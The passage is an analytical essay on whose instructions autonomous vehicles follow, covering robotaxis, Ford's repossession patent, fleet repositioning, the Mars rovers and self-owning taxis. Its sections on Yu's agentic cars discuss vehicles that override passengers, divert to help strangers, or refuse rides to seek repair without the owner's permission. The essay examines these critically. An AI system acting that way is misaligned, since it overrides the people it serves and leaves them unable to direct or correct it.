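Passengers most need to be able to stop the car when it is going the wrong way. The reporter whose Cruise car turned away from his destination in 2023 could not tell during the ride whether the car was following an order or malfunctioning.

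### A heart attack on the way to a restaurant

*From Autonomy to Agency* (Yu, 2025), an early version of the proposal for "agentic vehicles", compares how two cars would respond if a passenger had a heart attack on the way to a restaurant and could not speak. The first car, which Yu calls autonomous, keeps to its route and waits for a command. The second, which Yu calls agentic, detects the emergency and heads for the nearest hospital. It adjusts its speed, chooses smoother roads, warns the hospital and notifies the family.

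The first car follows its only instruction, though hardly anyone would want it to, including the passenger who gave it. She named a restaurant because she wanted dinner, which she can no longer have. The second car departs from her instruction and does what she would presumably ask for if she could. Yu points out that this requires the car to understand why people go to restaurants and hospitals. He allows the car to act without approval when the passenger is unable to give it, which suggests that a conscious passenger who would rather go home should still be taken there.

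The scenario assumes that the car has recognised the heart attack. The car would have to distinguish a heart attack from sleep, drunkenness or a panic attack, which are all far more common. Suppose, for illustration, that one ride in a million involves a heart attack, that the car detects nearly all of them, and that it raises a false alarm on one ride in 10,000. In a million rides, it would take about one passenger to hospital with a heart attack and about 100 without one. At Waymo's volume of 500,000 rides a week, that would be about 50 needless hospital visits a week.

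Taking healthy passengers to the hospital could still be justified, since wasting someone's evening is less serious than missing a heart attack that may kill them. But the car can reduce the number of unnecessary trips simply by asking "Are you all right?" before it changes course. If 98 of the 100 healthy passengers answer, only two of them end up at the hospital.

Driving to the nearest hospital is not always right either. A car has no defibrillator and nobody to use one, so it may be better to stop and let an ambulance crew come to the passenger. Whether that is quicker depends on where the ambulance is. The nearest hospital may also lack the unit she needs.

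The car's decision to drive on to the restaurant was consistent with J3016. A passenger's illness is not among the three events that bring a Level 4 vehicle to a minimal risk condition, although the phrase "should not be continued" could be read broadly enough to include it. SAE International lists managing emergencies among the tasks of the people who run a fleet, so in a robotaxi someone at the company would decide what to do, if the company found out about the illness. Waymo's passengers can press the pull-over button or call rider support, but not if they have lost consciousness.

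Yu also extends the idea to people outside the car, with the example of a vehicle that changes its destination because someone on the pavement is having a heart attack. The passenger's presumed wishes can't justify this diversion, because she might be glad to help or she might be on her way to collect a child. Diverting without asking her would put a stranger's need above her instruction, and that ranking would need a different justification.

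Yu and his colleagues are more cautious in the revised version of the proposal. They warn that mistaken inferences could set off false alarms, interfere with police work or expose private data, and they want clear legal and ethical limits on any such intervention. They also say a vehicle might try to save the greatest number of people even if that meant its owner would die.

### What remote staff decide and what stays with the car

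Under J3016, a staff member who sends a sick passenger's car to a hospital is dispatching it, not providing remote assistance. Remote assistance usually helps carry out the passenger's instruction, because its purpose is to let a stuck car continue the trip.

When a remote assistant supplies a path around roadworks, the automated driving system keeps driving. It steers along the path and still has to brake for a worker who steps out. A remote driver has much more power, because he can steer and brake in real time and overrule the system. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation. In one of its examples, a campus delivery vehicle has parked itself after a failure, and a remote driver brings it back to the yard.

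So during the detour around the roadworks, the car is autonomous from the assistant in braking but not in choosing its path. SAE International's standard blurs this slightly by defining remote assistance as providing "information or advice", although in its example of the empty bag the assistant instructs the car to proceed. Advice can be declined, so if a car is built to accept every path an assistant draws, the assistant is giving it orders.

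The fleet operator's assistants deal only with the obstacle in front of the car. They don't have the authority to allow something the operator has ruled out, so a passenger cannot get it by persuading them.

### Police officers and closed roads

A police officer can give a driverless car an order in the street. SAE International gives the example of an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign. The announcement is a condition that the system must sense and respond to, like a red light, so it does not make the officer a remote driver. The order works only if the system detects and interprets it.

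A human driver who doesn't understand an officer's order usually still knows that the officer is giving one. A driving system might detect only some parked vehicles and a gap between them. The Waymo car that tried to get past the highway patrol in November 2026 may not have been defying the police, because defiance requires recognising the order.

Officials can also contact the company. SAE International lists dealing with law enforcement and emergency responders among the functions of a fleet, which acts as the responsible party for vehicles in use. An order sent this way reaches every car at once and does not depend on what any car detects. A fire chief who wants a street clear, for example, could ask the operator to remove it from the map instead of relying on each car to recognize cones.

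The company applied California's freeway ban to its rides there, then chose to stop freeway rides in other states too. Passengers who wanted to take the freeway could no longer do so in San Francisco because of the state's decision, or in Phoenix because of the company's.

The car follows orders from the officer and the department, but neither is a full principal because the car is not making the trip for them.

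### A route past a paying business

In a 2014 Atlantic article, the philosopher Patrick Lin raised the possibility of a self-driving car taking its passenger past a business that had paid for the exposure. The car would still deliver her to the address she gave, and she might never learn that the payment had affected her route.

In the small network of four junctions, the operator would have to change very little to divert a car. In normal traffic, the best path from A to D is A-C-B-D, which takes 8 minutes, while A-C-D takes 10. Suppose a doughnut shop on the road from C to D pays the operator 60 cents for each car that passes. If the operator values a minute at 20 cents, it can enter the payment as a discount of 3 minutes. The planner then counts A-C-D as 7 minutes and chooses it, and the passenger's trip takes 2 minutes longer. Any discount of more than 2 minutes would have the same effect.

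Dijkstra's algorithm and the car both work exactly as before. The car has disobeyed the passenger if she asked for the fastest route, but not if she gave only an address, because that left the route open. In that case, the operator used the freedom to choose a route for its own benefit. Most passengers would still feel cheated, because they assume a hired car chooses routes on their behalf.

The arrangement would be easier to defend if the operator told passengers about it and shared the money with them, for example by offering a cheaper ride that passes the shop. A passenger who accepted would be choosing the longer route herself. If the operator keeps the payment secret, she can't object to it, whereas a passenger whom Waymo refuses to take to the zoo at least knows about the refusal.

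### The car that repossesses itself

Ford applied for a patent on a car that could follow a lender's instructions over those of its usual driver. The company filed the application, "Systems and Methods to Repossess a Vehicle", in August 2021, and the US patent office published it on 23 February 2023, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Future Ford vehicles could repossess themselves if drivers miss payments*.

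The measures in the application become more severe the longer the borrower ignores the debt. Fortune (2023) reported that the system could disable cruise control and the automated windows if she does not acknowledge an overdue-payment notice. It could then put the car into a "lockout condition". The Drive, which first reported the application, describes a provision for emergencies, in which the car's camera and a neural network could help determine whether the emergency is genuine.

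A self-driving car could then use its sensors to check whether it was in a garage and, if it was not, leave without the owner's knowledge. The Truth About Cars' *Driving Dystopia* quotes the proposed destinations, which include a spot "more convenient for a tow truck" and the premises of the repossession agency. If the lender judged that repossession was not worth the cost, the car could drive itself to a junkyard.

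Ford said at the time that it had no plans to use the idea in its patent application. Snopes points out that this was only an application and that Ford receives more than 1,000 patents a year. An editor's note in Auto Dealer Today's *Ford Files for Repossession-Tech Patent* (2023) adds that the company later stopped pursuing both the application and the idea.

It is still a useful test case. To a neighbour watching it leave, the car would seem to be deciding for itself where to go, because it drives with nobody inside, finds its own way, and leaves against the borrower's wishes. Although the borrower has no control over the destination, the car has no discretion over it either, because the lender has ordered it to go to the agency.

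The car would need more judgement to apply the provision for emergencies, which might let the borrower have her way, than to depart. If the borrower says that her child needs a hospital, the system cannot tell from the lender's orders whether that is true, so a neural network has to assess the evidence from the camera.

A borrower who signs a car loan agrees that the lender can take back the car if she stops paying, and a lender might argue that this covers having the car drive itself away. It is less clear that she agreed to that method, which matters when the lender's records are wrong. A borrower who has paid can show the receipt to a tow-truck driver, who may listen, but she has no such chance if the car has already driven off. John Van Alst, a senior attorney at the National Consumer Law Center, told Fortune that Ford seemed to be "opening up a can of worms" that a manufacturer had no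 need to open.

### Does refusing make a car more autonomous?

Refusing an instruction arguably shows that a car has some autonomy. If a car carries out every instruction, the passenger controls everything she cares to mention. To refuse, the car needs a standard other than her latest instruction, and it has to apply that standard to the situation. Similarly, we think an accountant who signs whatever a client gives him exercises little independent judgement.

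Yu's examples are the best support for the argument. Besides the car that drives to the hospital, Yu describes one that detects it needs a repair, refuses to give a ride and drives itself to a repair shop, "with or without the permission of its human owner". This car decides whether to travel and where to go, which are decisions that J3016 leaves to users.

Many refusals involve no judgement. A turnstile blocks passengers without tickets. A robotaxi that refuses a trip to the zoo has only checked whether the address is inside its service area, and Ford's car leaves the drive because a lender told it to. Both cars may look independent because they defy one person, but they are following someone else's instructions. The number of refusals is also a poor measure of autonomy, because a company could make its cars seem more autonomous by shrinking the service area.

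The two sides are arguing about different relations, so it helps to say whom the car is autonomous from, as with the route and the destination. One way to tell whom the car was following is to ask whose change of mind would have reversed the refusal. If Waymo had redrawn its boundary a month earlier, the car would have gone to the zoo, so it was following Waymo. If the lender had cancelled its order, Ford's car would have stayed in the drive, so it was following the lender. When no one has given an order that settles the case, as when a system judges that a slumped passenger is ill, the vehicle makes the decision.

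As with the car that turned left because of a fire engine, the manufacturer's engineers supplied only a rule, and the system had to determine whether it applied. The test therefore does not always lead back to the manufacturer, even though its engineers could have written different software.

The critic has a point when a rule leaves the vehicle little to work out. Suppose the engineers write "stop if visibility falls below 50 metres". The system only has to measure visibility and stop, much as a thermostat responds to temperature. If they write "stop if it is no longer safe to continue", the system has to weigh the fog against the traffic, the road and the distance to the next lay-by. The passenger is stopped early in both cases, but the vehicle decides far more in the second.

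Yu's repair example could fit three cases, and Yu does not say which. If the owner would approve of the repair, the car is serving him without asking him first. If he has refused it, the car is either following someone else, such as a manufacturer that insists on maintenance, or acting on a standard that no principal gave it. Only a car acting on its own standard in this way would come close to being self-directed.

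Agreeing to a request can be as independent as refusing it. A taxi driver who dislikes going to Queens but thinks it over and goes anyway has made a decision just as much as one who refuses.

### The horse at the cliff

People who want a car that can refuse for good reasons sometimes compare it to a horse. A horse will probably stop before the edge of a cliff, however firmly its rider urges it on. The horse is not rebelling, and it will follow the reins again once she turns it around.

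*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, a NASA report (Flemisch, Adams et al., 2003), develops the horse into a model for designing automated vehicles. It begins with a cyclist who is late for an appointment and keeps having to stop in a crowded park because he cannot steer around people and read a map at the same time. He sees a mounted policeman moving easily through the crowd while attending to other things. The policeman can do this because the horse avoids obstacles and, when it is unsure of the way, slows down and gets the rider involved again.

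A rider can hold the reins tight and direct the horse closely, or loosen them and let it pick its own path. Flemisch and colleagues wanted vehicles to offer the same range of control, perhaps through a control stick that pushes back against the hand. Such a vehicle should do what its user wants "unless there is good cause for deviation", balancing her wishes against threats to itself and, presumably, to its occupants. When it deviates, she should be able to sense how serious the situation is and what the vehicle proposes to do. If she is incapacitated, it should manoeuvre to a safe state, which is closer to a minimal risk condition than to Yu's drive to the hospital.

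The comparison shows that a refusal can be narrow, since a horse that refuses to walk off a cliff still lets its rider choose the destination. It also explains why a passenger might want a car that sometimes refuses. She can look away from the road only if she trusts the car not to obey an instruction that would make it hit a wall.

The comparison with a horse breaks down over the reason for refusing. A horse stops because it could die, which also protects its rider, whereas a car has no life to protect. Flemisch and colleagues write of threats to the vehicle's "well-being", but damage to a robotaxi is a loss to its owner. The car's engineers decided how much weight to give the passenger, the bodywork and the cyclist in the next lane.

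A robotaxi that refuses its passenger may be following someone else's orders. A lender may have contacted it, or the company that runs it may have changed where it can drive during the trip. Its refusal therefore doesn't show that it acted on its own account, as a horse's refusal at a cliff seems to, since nobody else is giving the horse orders. The passenger also lacks a rider's direct control. Like someone in the back of a horse-drawn cab, she can make requests but can't feel what is happening at the front.

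Horses also refuse for bad reasons. Flemisch and colleagues note that some become "barn-sour", or reluctant to leave the barn, when separated from the herd. Inconsistent handling can lead a horse to ignore its rider, and a horse may test whether an inexperienced rider is really in charge. They warn that riding takes training and vigilance. A commercial vehicle should not refuse trips for reasons like these, so its manufacturer, its operator or lawmakers will have to specify which reasons are good enough.

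### Whose instruction prevailed

| Case | Whose instruction prevailed | What the vehicle decided |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger wants an address outside the service area | The operator's | Nothing |
| The passenger wants to break the speed limit | The legislature's | How fast to drive within the limit |
| Fog ends the trip early | The engineers' general rule | When to give up and where to stop |
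| The passenger demands a stop | The passenger's | Where to stop |
| The passenger asks to take the wheel in a tight bend | The passenger's, after a delay | When to hand over |
| Heart attack, and the car drives on | The passenger's original instruction | The route to the restaurant |
| Heart attack, and the car goes to a hospital | Nobody's, though the car serves the passenger's presumed wish | That she is ill, and which hospital to use |
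| A remote assistant supplies a path around roadworks | The passenger's on the destination, the assistant's on the path | Steering and braking along the path |
| California bars driverless Waymo cars from freeways | The state's | Which surface streets to use |
| Waymo suspends freeway rides in Phoenix | The operator's | Which surface streets to use |
| The route passes a paying business | The passenger's on the destination, the operator's on what counts as the best route | The path with the lowest adjusted cost |
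| Ford's proposed car leaves for the repossession agency | The lender's | The route, and whether a claimed emergency is genuine |
| The Cruise car turns away from the destination in 2023 | Nobody's, if it was a malfunction | Nothing that anyone would call a decision |

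## Vehicles that select a destination without being given one

After a robotaxi drops off a passenger, it can wait where it is, drive to a part of town where it is more likely to find a rider, or return to a depot to charge. If it drives off, no passenger chose its destination, and often no employee did either.

*Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) cites California Public Utilities Commission data showing that Waymo's cars spent 44 per cent of their driving time without passengers in late 2025. That share includes trips to charging hubs, and probably also trips to collect riders who had already booked, so software did not choose the destination of every empty trip.

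In J3016, SAE International accepts that "timing, route planning and even destination selection may also be automated" in a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, as long as the software serves purposes that a dispatcher or dispatching company has defined.

Since a dispatcher counts as a user, a destination can be user-determined even if no person picked it. A dispatcher who sets the purpose on Monday and lets the software choose the places may not know which street a car is heading for on Thursday. The dispatcher delegates more than a passenger, who lets the car choose only the route to one place.

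### How fleet software moves empty cars

Sending an empty car towards expected riders is called repositioning. Human drivers for Uber or Lyft decide where to wait, and the platform can influence them only indirectly, for instance through prices. *The Robotaxi Placement Problem* (2026) points out that robotaxi companies control their fleets centrally, so they can work out positions for all their idle cars together.

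Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Contextual Optimization for Vehicle Repositioning*, describe a method that repeats the same steps in every period:

1. The software counts the idle cars, the cars in motion and the waiting riders in each region of the city.
2. It forecasts how many new requests will come from each region.
3. It commits some idle cars to drive empty towards regions where it expects high demand, and holds the rest back.
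4. When the actual requests arrive, it assigns cars to riders. A car already driving empty can pick up someone on the way who is going to the same region.
5. The new positions of the cars become the starting point for the next round.

Step 3 is risky because the software commits the cars before it knows the demand. An empty trip costs money and takes a car out of service until it arrives. Empty trips by a large fleet also add to traffic, so Zhang and colleagues include a formula that relates the number of vehicles in a region to their speed. The software can then account for the congestion its own cars would cause.

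Developers usually train demand forecasts to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the business results of the decisions based on them, because some errors hurt the business more than others. Predicting ten riders too many may change nothing in a region that already has plenty of idle cars, but it could send ten cars needlessly to a region that has none. On ride-hailing data from New York City, their approach produced 7.7 to 9.1 per cent more business benefit than the same forecasting model trained for accuracy.

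It even beat the same repositioning method given the actual demand instead of a forecast. The method plans only a limited number of periods ahead and simplifies the traffic, so a forecast that is wrong in a useful direction can probably make up for some of those limitations. The operator's objective therefore affects what the software predicts as well as where it sends the cars.

Afèche and colleagues also account for battery charge. They estimate that a Jaguar I-PACE, one of Waymo's models, could run down its battery in about six hours of continuous city driving, and that charging it back to 80 per cent takes around an hour. They model the fleet as a steady flow of vehicles between locations and battery levels, and solve for the flow that earns the most profit, meaning revenue minus the cost of empty driving. In the best solution, each location has its own battery threshold. Cars below the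 threshold return to the depot, and only cars above it may go elsewhere to look for riders.

In a case study based on New York taxi records from 2025, taking the battery into account raised profit by at least 10.5 per cent over a stand-in for a policy that ignores it. Simple rules closed more than 80 per cent of the gap. The gain was calculated, not measured in a trial with real cars.

In this model, a car leaves a busy street to charge because charging is worth more to the operator than another hour on the road, though the car may look as if it is attending to its own needs. A car near the depot may go in with its battery still fairly full because the detour is short.

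### Two zones and two objectives

Suppose an empty car can go to either of two zones. In zone 1 it has a 0.6 chance of finding a rider who pays $12, and driving there costs $2. In zone 2 the chance is only 0.3, but the fare is $25 and the drive costs $1. The operator pays for the drive whether or not a rider turns up, so the expected profits are:

- Zone 1: 0.6 × $12 − $2 = $5.20
- Zone 2: 0.3 × $25 − $1 = $6.50

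If the operator wants the most profit, the car goes to zone 2. If the operator wants to serve the most riders, the car goes to zone 1, where it is twice as likely to find a rider. The maps, the forecasts and nearly all the software can be the same in both cases.

An operator could also combine the two objectives by adding a bonus of v dollars for each rider served, perhaps because it wants more people to try the service. Zone 1 is then worth 5.20 + 0.6v and zone 2 is worth 6.50 + 0.3v, so zone 1 is worth more when the bonus is above about $4.33. A manager who raises the bonus from $4 to $5 therefore sends the car to zone 1 instead of zone 2 without specifying either zone.

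*The Robotaxi Placement Problem* uses a different objective, minimising riders' expected wait. Suppose the zones are ten minutes apart and the car can answer a request from either. If the car waits in zone 1, there is a 0.3 chance that a rider in zone 2 will wait ten minutes, so the expected wait is 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes. If it waits in zone 2, the expected wait is 0.6 × 10 = 6 minutes, so this objective also favours zone 1.

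The best place for a car depends on where the other cars in the fleet are. If a car is already in zone 2, a second car there earns a fare only if two riders appear. If the chance of that is 0.05, the second car's expected profit is 0.05 × $25 − $1 = $0.25, so a fleet that maximises profit would send it to zone 1, where its expected profit is $5.20. *The Robotaxi Placement Problem* describes the same effect on waiting times. When several riders appear in one area, the nearest car can take only one of them, and the others have to wait for cars from farther away.

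### Whether the car or the fleet selects

Because the cars' best positions depend on each other, it makes sense for one program to select them all. Each car then receives its destination much as it would receive a passenger's address. Its route planner selects only the route, though a bystander might think the car had chosen the destination too.

An operator could instead install the repositioning software in each car. Given the same forecasts, objective and information about the rest of the fleet, the car would go to the same zone. It would now select the destination itself, so it would be autonomous from the company's staff in choosing a zone, but the company would still determine what makes one zone better than another.

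In both arrangements, the operator's objective and the facts about demand together determine the zone, so the computer's location does not change whose purpose the trip serves. It does affect which machine selects the zone, which would matter to an engineer looking for a fault.

The car's destination can change even when nobody at the company has changed their mind. If a concert hall cancels its evening show, for example, the forecast changes and the car may go to another zone. A manager who changes the goal from profit to the number of riders served may also redirect empty cars all over the city at once.

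### Driving to places that scientists choose

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover in real time, so it has to do much of its driving alone. Its self-driving software, AutoNav, makes three-dimensional maps of the ground ahead, identifies hazards and plans a way around them without further direction from Earth.

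AutoNav doesn't choose where the Perseverance rover goes. A team of specialists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built and runs the rover for NASA, works out a route and plans the rover's activities. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover ‘Takes the Wheel’* (2021) explains that once the team approves the plan, it sends the instructions to Mars, and the rover carries them out the next day. The destination at the time was a dried-up river delta that might hold traces of ancient life. In NASA's *How Perseverance Drives on Mars* (2022), the drivers plan routes with specific stops and increasingly let the rover choose how to reach them.

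In the summer of 2023, the Mars rover Perseverance crossed a field of boulders called Snowdrift Peak. The straight-line route, including two stops at boulders the scientists wanted to inspect, was 520 metres long. The rover drove 759 metres, or 46 per cent farther, according to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023). Much of the extra distance came from detours the rover chose around rocks that the planners didn't know about, because the rocks did not show up in the images from orbit.

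People also limit the rover's detours. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Roving on the Edge* that in its standard autonomous mode the rover avoids both the hazards it detects and "keepout zones" that planners specify in advance. They report that over 90 per cent of all its driving was autonomous. That figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown of the distance driven up to December 2025, which gives 75 per cent in the standard autonomous mode and 23 per cent in a mode where the rover simply follows a path from Earth.

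When a goal proves unreachable, people decide whether to give it up. The scientists wanted to examine bedrock at Midtoya, but the rover's wheels slipped by more than 94 per cent on sandy slopes of around 20 degrees, so it hardly moved. The team chose to go elsewhere. Software can measure slip and halt a drive, but to decide that the bedrock was no longer worth the effort, the team had to compare it with everything else they hoped to study.

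### Rocks that a rover selects

An older rover, Curiosity, selects some of its scientific targets itself. Its ChemCam instrument fires a laser at a rock up to about 7 metres away and analyses the light from the resulting plasma to determine the rock's composition. Since 2016, software called AEGIS has been able to pick the rock. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes how AEGIS finds geological features in the rover's images, ranks them, selects among them and immediately points the instrument.

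AEGIS usually chooses a laser target before the rover has sent the images to Earth, so no scientist has yet seen the rock. Scientists supply the criteria, such as size or brightness. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Can Choose Laser Targets on Its Own* (2016), the criteria can change with the rover's surroundings and with what the scientists want to measure. At that time, scientists still picked most of the targets. In a second mode, they choose a small feature in advance, such as a thin vein in a rock, and AEGIS works out exactly where to aim.

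AEGIS's main mode resembles a passenger's request for "a pharmacy", because the scientists describe a kind of target and the software chooses the rock. The second mode is closer to a street address. AEGIS can work without information about why geologists care about bright rocks, just as a robotaxi can work without information about why a company wants profit. If the scientists used size instead of brightness as the criterion, the laser might hit a different rock.

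Curiosity chooses where to point a laser, which is a smaller decision than choosing where to drive. But a rover that ranked places to visit by similar criteria would likewise select its destination using its scientists' definition of a good one.

### A language model plans two drives

Planners normally mark a Mars rover's route with waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions, usually spaced no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025, JPL gave this job to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that can also analyse images. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the resulting drives as the first on another world planned by artificial intelligence.

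The model used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that it built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its drafts, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

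JPL's engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic, the engineers also reviewed the plans and made minor changes, although NASA JPL writes that the model created the route "without the input of human route planners". In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs that the model had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers split the route more precisely there.

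Anthropic also reports that the engineers estimate the method will halve the time they spend planning routes. Anthropic sells the model, and two drives are not much evidence for a saving of that size.

NASA JPL automated part of the work of the planning team on Earth by having the model select waypoints, a task J3016 leaves to users. But neither JPL nor Anthropic says the model chose the drives' destinations or the reasons for going there. The rover's own discretion didn't change, since it still received waypoints by radio and had to get from one to the next.

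### A taxi that owns itself

In a 2013 talk in Edinburgh, Mike Hearn, a software engineer who worked on the digital currency Bitcoin, imagined a driverless taxi that belonged to nobody. Unlike Waymo's cars and NASA's rovers, it would have no organisation behind it. It would compete for passengers, collect fares in bitcoin and pay for its own fuel and repairs. If it did well, it could pay for more cars or hire programmers to improve its software. Bitcoin suited the idea because a program can hold it with a secret key, without the legal identity that a bank asks for.

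Removing the owner changes little about where the taxi goes. Between rides, it still calculates $5.20 for zone 1 and $6.50 for zone 2, and drives to zone 2. The passenger who gets in there still names an address and the taxi takes her to it, so she is its principal during the ride.

One possible difference between this robotaxi and an ordinary one is that it keeps the money it earns instead of passing it to an operator. But the money only pays for repairs, which keep the taxi running so that it can earn more. Unless something in that cycle matters to the taxi, it earns "for itself" only in the sense that nobody else receives the profit.

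Whoever first programmed Hearn's taxi to make a profit would have chosen its purpose, as the founder of a charitable trust does. A trust may go on paying for a school a hundred years after its founder died. It has no owner in the ordinary sense, and its founder can no longer change her mind, but its purpose is still the one she chose.

The taxi might also be less independent of other people than its lack of an owner suggests. Anyone who can alter its software can redirect it, including a programmer it has hired to improve its code. A city can refuse it a licence or tow it away. Courts treat property as belonging to people and organisations, so a judge might well decide that the taxi and its bitcoin belong to somebody.

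Owning a car is separate from directing where it goes. An owner could let a car go wherever its software took it, and a car that nobody owned could keep following one fixed program until it wore out.

### Motivations and a machine's "own agenda"

Computer scientists have tried to define when a machine has goals of its own. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (1995), Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno define a goal as a state of affairs to bring about, and a motivation as a desire or preference that can give rise to goals. One of their examples of a motivation is greed, which does not describe a specific state of affairs but might lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank.

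In their framework, an agent is anything that serves a goal, even someone else's, so a cup is an agent while it holds somebody's tea. An autonomous agent also has motivations and generates its own goals from them.

"Be in zone 2" is a goal in this sense. Maximising profit is more like greed, since it mentions no place but produces new goals as demand shifts. The repositioning software is an autonomous agent if the profit objective is its own motivation, but if the motivation belongs to the operator, the software is only working out what the operator's greed requires. Luck and d'Inverno's distinction explains how a machine can generate goals that nobody gave it, but not how to tell whether a motivation written into software belongs to the software or to its operator. The problem is harder for Hearn's taxi, which has no operator to whom the motivation could belong.

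In 1997, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", which seems to require that the system set its own aims. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes this alongside Michael Wooldridge's 1999 definition, in which agents act autonomously to meet "their design objectives". Wooldridge's definition covers machines whose designers set their aims.

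Franklin and Graesser's idea of an agent's "own" agenda is weaker than it sounds, because they placed a thermostat at the low end of their range of agents. A thermostat has its own agenda in that it keeps acting on the temperature without anyone prompting it. A repositioning robotaxi has its own agenda in the same sense, as does Curiosity when AEGIS is running.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which would usually come from a principal. A fleet's software may run for weeks without a new instruction, so it has considerable autonomy in this sense. None of these definitions depends on whether a machine could give up its agenda.

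### What full self-direction would require

The empty robotaxi selects a place on its operator's behalf. A self-directed vehicle would need aims of its own, though these could include helping others. A volunteer who drives patients to hospital, for example, has her own aim of helping, so she might look for other people to help if the hospital stopped organising the lifts. If Waymo stopped wanting passengers, however, there would be no reason left for its cars to go to either zone.

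Hearn's taxi may serve no living person's ends, but a self-directed vehicle would also have to be able to revise its ends. The taxi cannot do this because it cannot evaluate whether money is worth earning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a view of agency, which they associate with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt among others, that stresses the ability to reflect on one's own desires. For example, a dog might just eat when hungry, whereas a person can ask why she eats under stress and decide to change.

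To revise an end, the taxi would have to assess it against something else it valued and give it up for that reason. If the taxi were programmed from the start to switch from profit to free hospital trips after its first million dollars, the switch would not count as revision, because the taxi would be following an instruction it always had. A change caused by a memory fault that scrambled its objective would not count either, because it would be accidental.

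A fully self-directed vehicle would also have to be free of any party entitled to redirect it. The Mars rover Perseverance is not self-directed in this sense, because its team is entitled to send it somewhere else tomorrow. This is true even though a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, according to Anthropic, and nobody on Earth can stop it during that time.

Without two qualifications, no human would meet this last condition. A police officer who closes a road restricts every driver on it, but the drivers still govern their own lives. A taxi driver lets passengers direct him, but he agreed to that and can stop taking passengers. A vehicle fails the condition only if someone else has a standing right to set its goals, and the vehicle did not grant that right and cannot withdraw it.

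| Case | Whose ends it serves | Whether it can revise them | Who is entitled to redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty robotaxi | The operator's | No | The operator |
| Perseverance | NASA's | No | The rover team |
| Hearn's taxi with a fixed program | The passenger's during a ride, otherwise those its first programmer wrote in | No | The passenger during a ride, otherwise perhaps nobody |
| A human taxi driver | The passenger's and his own | Yes | The passenger and any employer, for as long as he agrees |

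Engineers might work on the first two conditions, but they could not build the third into a car, because it depends on what owners, courts and legislatures accept. A prisoner meets the first two, since she has ends of her own and can revise them, but not the third, since the guards decide where she may go. If Waymo gave up every right over one of its cars, the car would still have no ends of its own, and it would keep driving to profitable zones until its battery ran out.

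Hardly anyone has a reason to build a vehicle that meets all three conditions, because it could abandon the job its owner wants done. An operator buys cars to carry passengers, and NASA sent Perseverance to Mars to collect rock samples.

### Where a machine's ends come from

Some people would say that the first condition is impossible for any machine to meet, because designers gave every machine its objectives. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

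1. If someone else gave a system its ends, those ends are not its own.
2. Designers gave every machine its ends, either directly or by choosing how it would learn them.
3. Therefore no machine has ends of its own.

The usual reply is that human ends also have outside causes. People do not choose their genes, their parents or the language they grow up speaking, and all of these affect what they come to want. If an outside cause were enough to make an end somebody else's, nobody would have any ends of their own. It is hard to believe that a volunteer who drives patients to hospital has no ends of her own, even if she learned to care about them from her mother.

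A defender of the argument can answer that causing a goal is different from giving one. Evolution caused human desires without anyone intending them, whereas an engineer who writes "maximise profit" intends a particular goal for a purpose of her own. This difference is real and explains why the robotaxi's objective seems to belong to the company.

But parents also intend particular ends for their children. A baker may bring up his daughter to love baking because he wants someone to take over the shop. If she thinks it over as an adult, tries other work and comes back to the bakery, most people would accept that the ambition is now hers, even though her father gave it to her for his own benefit. They would be less sure if she had never been able to consider anything else. This suggests that whether someone can later reconsider an end matters more than who gave it to them, which is a reason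 to doubt the first premise.

The second premise is also less secure than it looks, because it fits a trained system less well than it fits a cost function that an engineer wrote. Training can produce tendencies that nobody intended, like those of the driving networks that ignored their commands. A designer who chose the training data caused such a tendency, but it would be odd to say that she gave it to the network as an end. However, the tendency may be only a defect.

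Those who deny that machines can have their own ends must therefore explain why an end that a designer supplied doesn't count, without also ruling out the baker's daughter's ends. They could point to the designer's intention, the machine's inability to reconsider, or its having nothing at stake. The inability to reconsider is an objection to present machines, and doesn't show that no possible machine could have its own ends.

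Their opponents have just as much left to explain. The fact that human ends have outside causes does not show that any machine has ends of its own, since a thermostat's temperature setting has an outside cause too. They must explain how an end that came from outside becomes one's own. If they answer that the system can revise the end, they must explain how revision differs from following a more complicated program, and whether a system that feels nothing can value one end above another.

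Suppose Hearn's taxi stopped going to zone 2 and began taking patients to hospital for free. An engineer would first suspect a bug or a hacker, and would usually be right. To show that the taxi had revised its goals, she would need evidence that it had weighed profit against something else and dropped profit as a result. She could also criticise the change and see whether the taxi defended or reconsidered it, though Nyholm says cars can do neither.

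## How degrees of autonomy are measured

Several engineers and researchers have published scales that seem to show how autonomous a machine is. The scales measure different things, such as how much of the driving a system does, how often a person steps in, or how many goals a machine can pursue. Hardly any record who chose the destination.

### Why the SAE levels do not rank vehicles

J3016's levels run from 0 to 5, but SAE International warns against treating them as a ranking in which a Level 4 car is more autonomous than a Level 3 car. It describes the levels as nominal (labels, like bus route numbers) rather than ordinal (positions in an order, like places in a race). A higher level does not imply a better or more sophisticated system, or one that companies will deploy later, according to SAE International. The organization also rules out fractions such as Level 2.5, because each level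 stands for one particular division of work between a person and a system.

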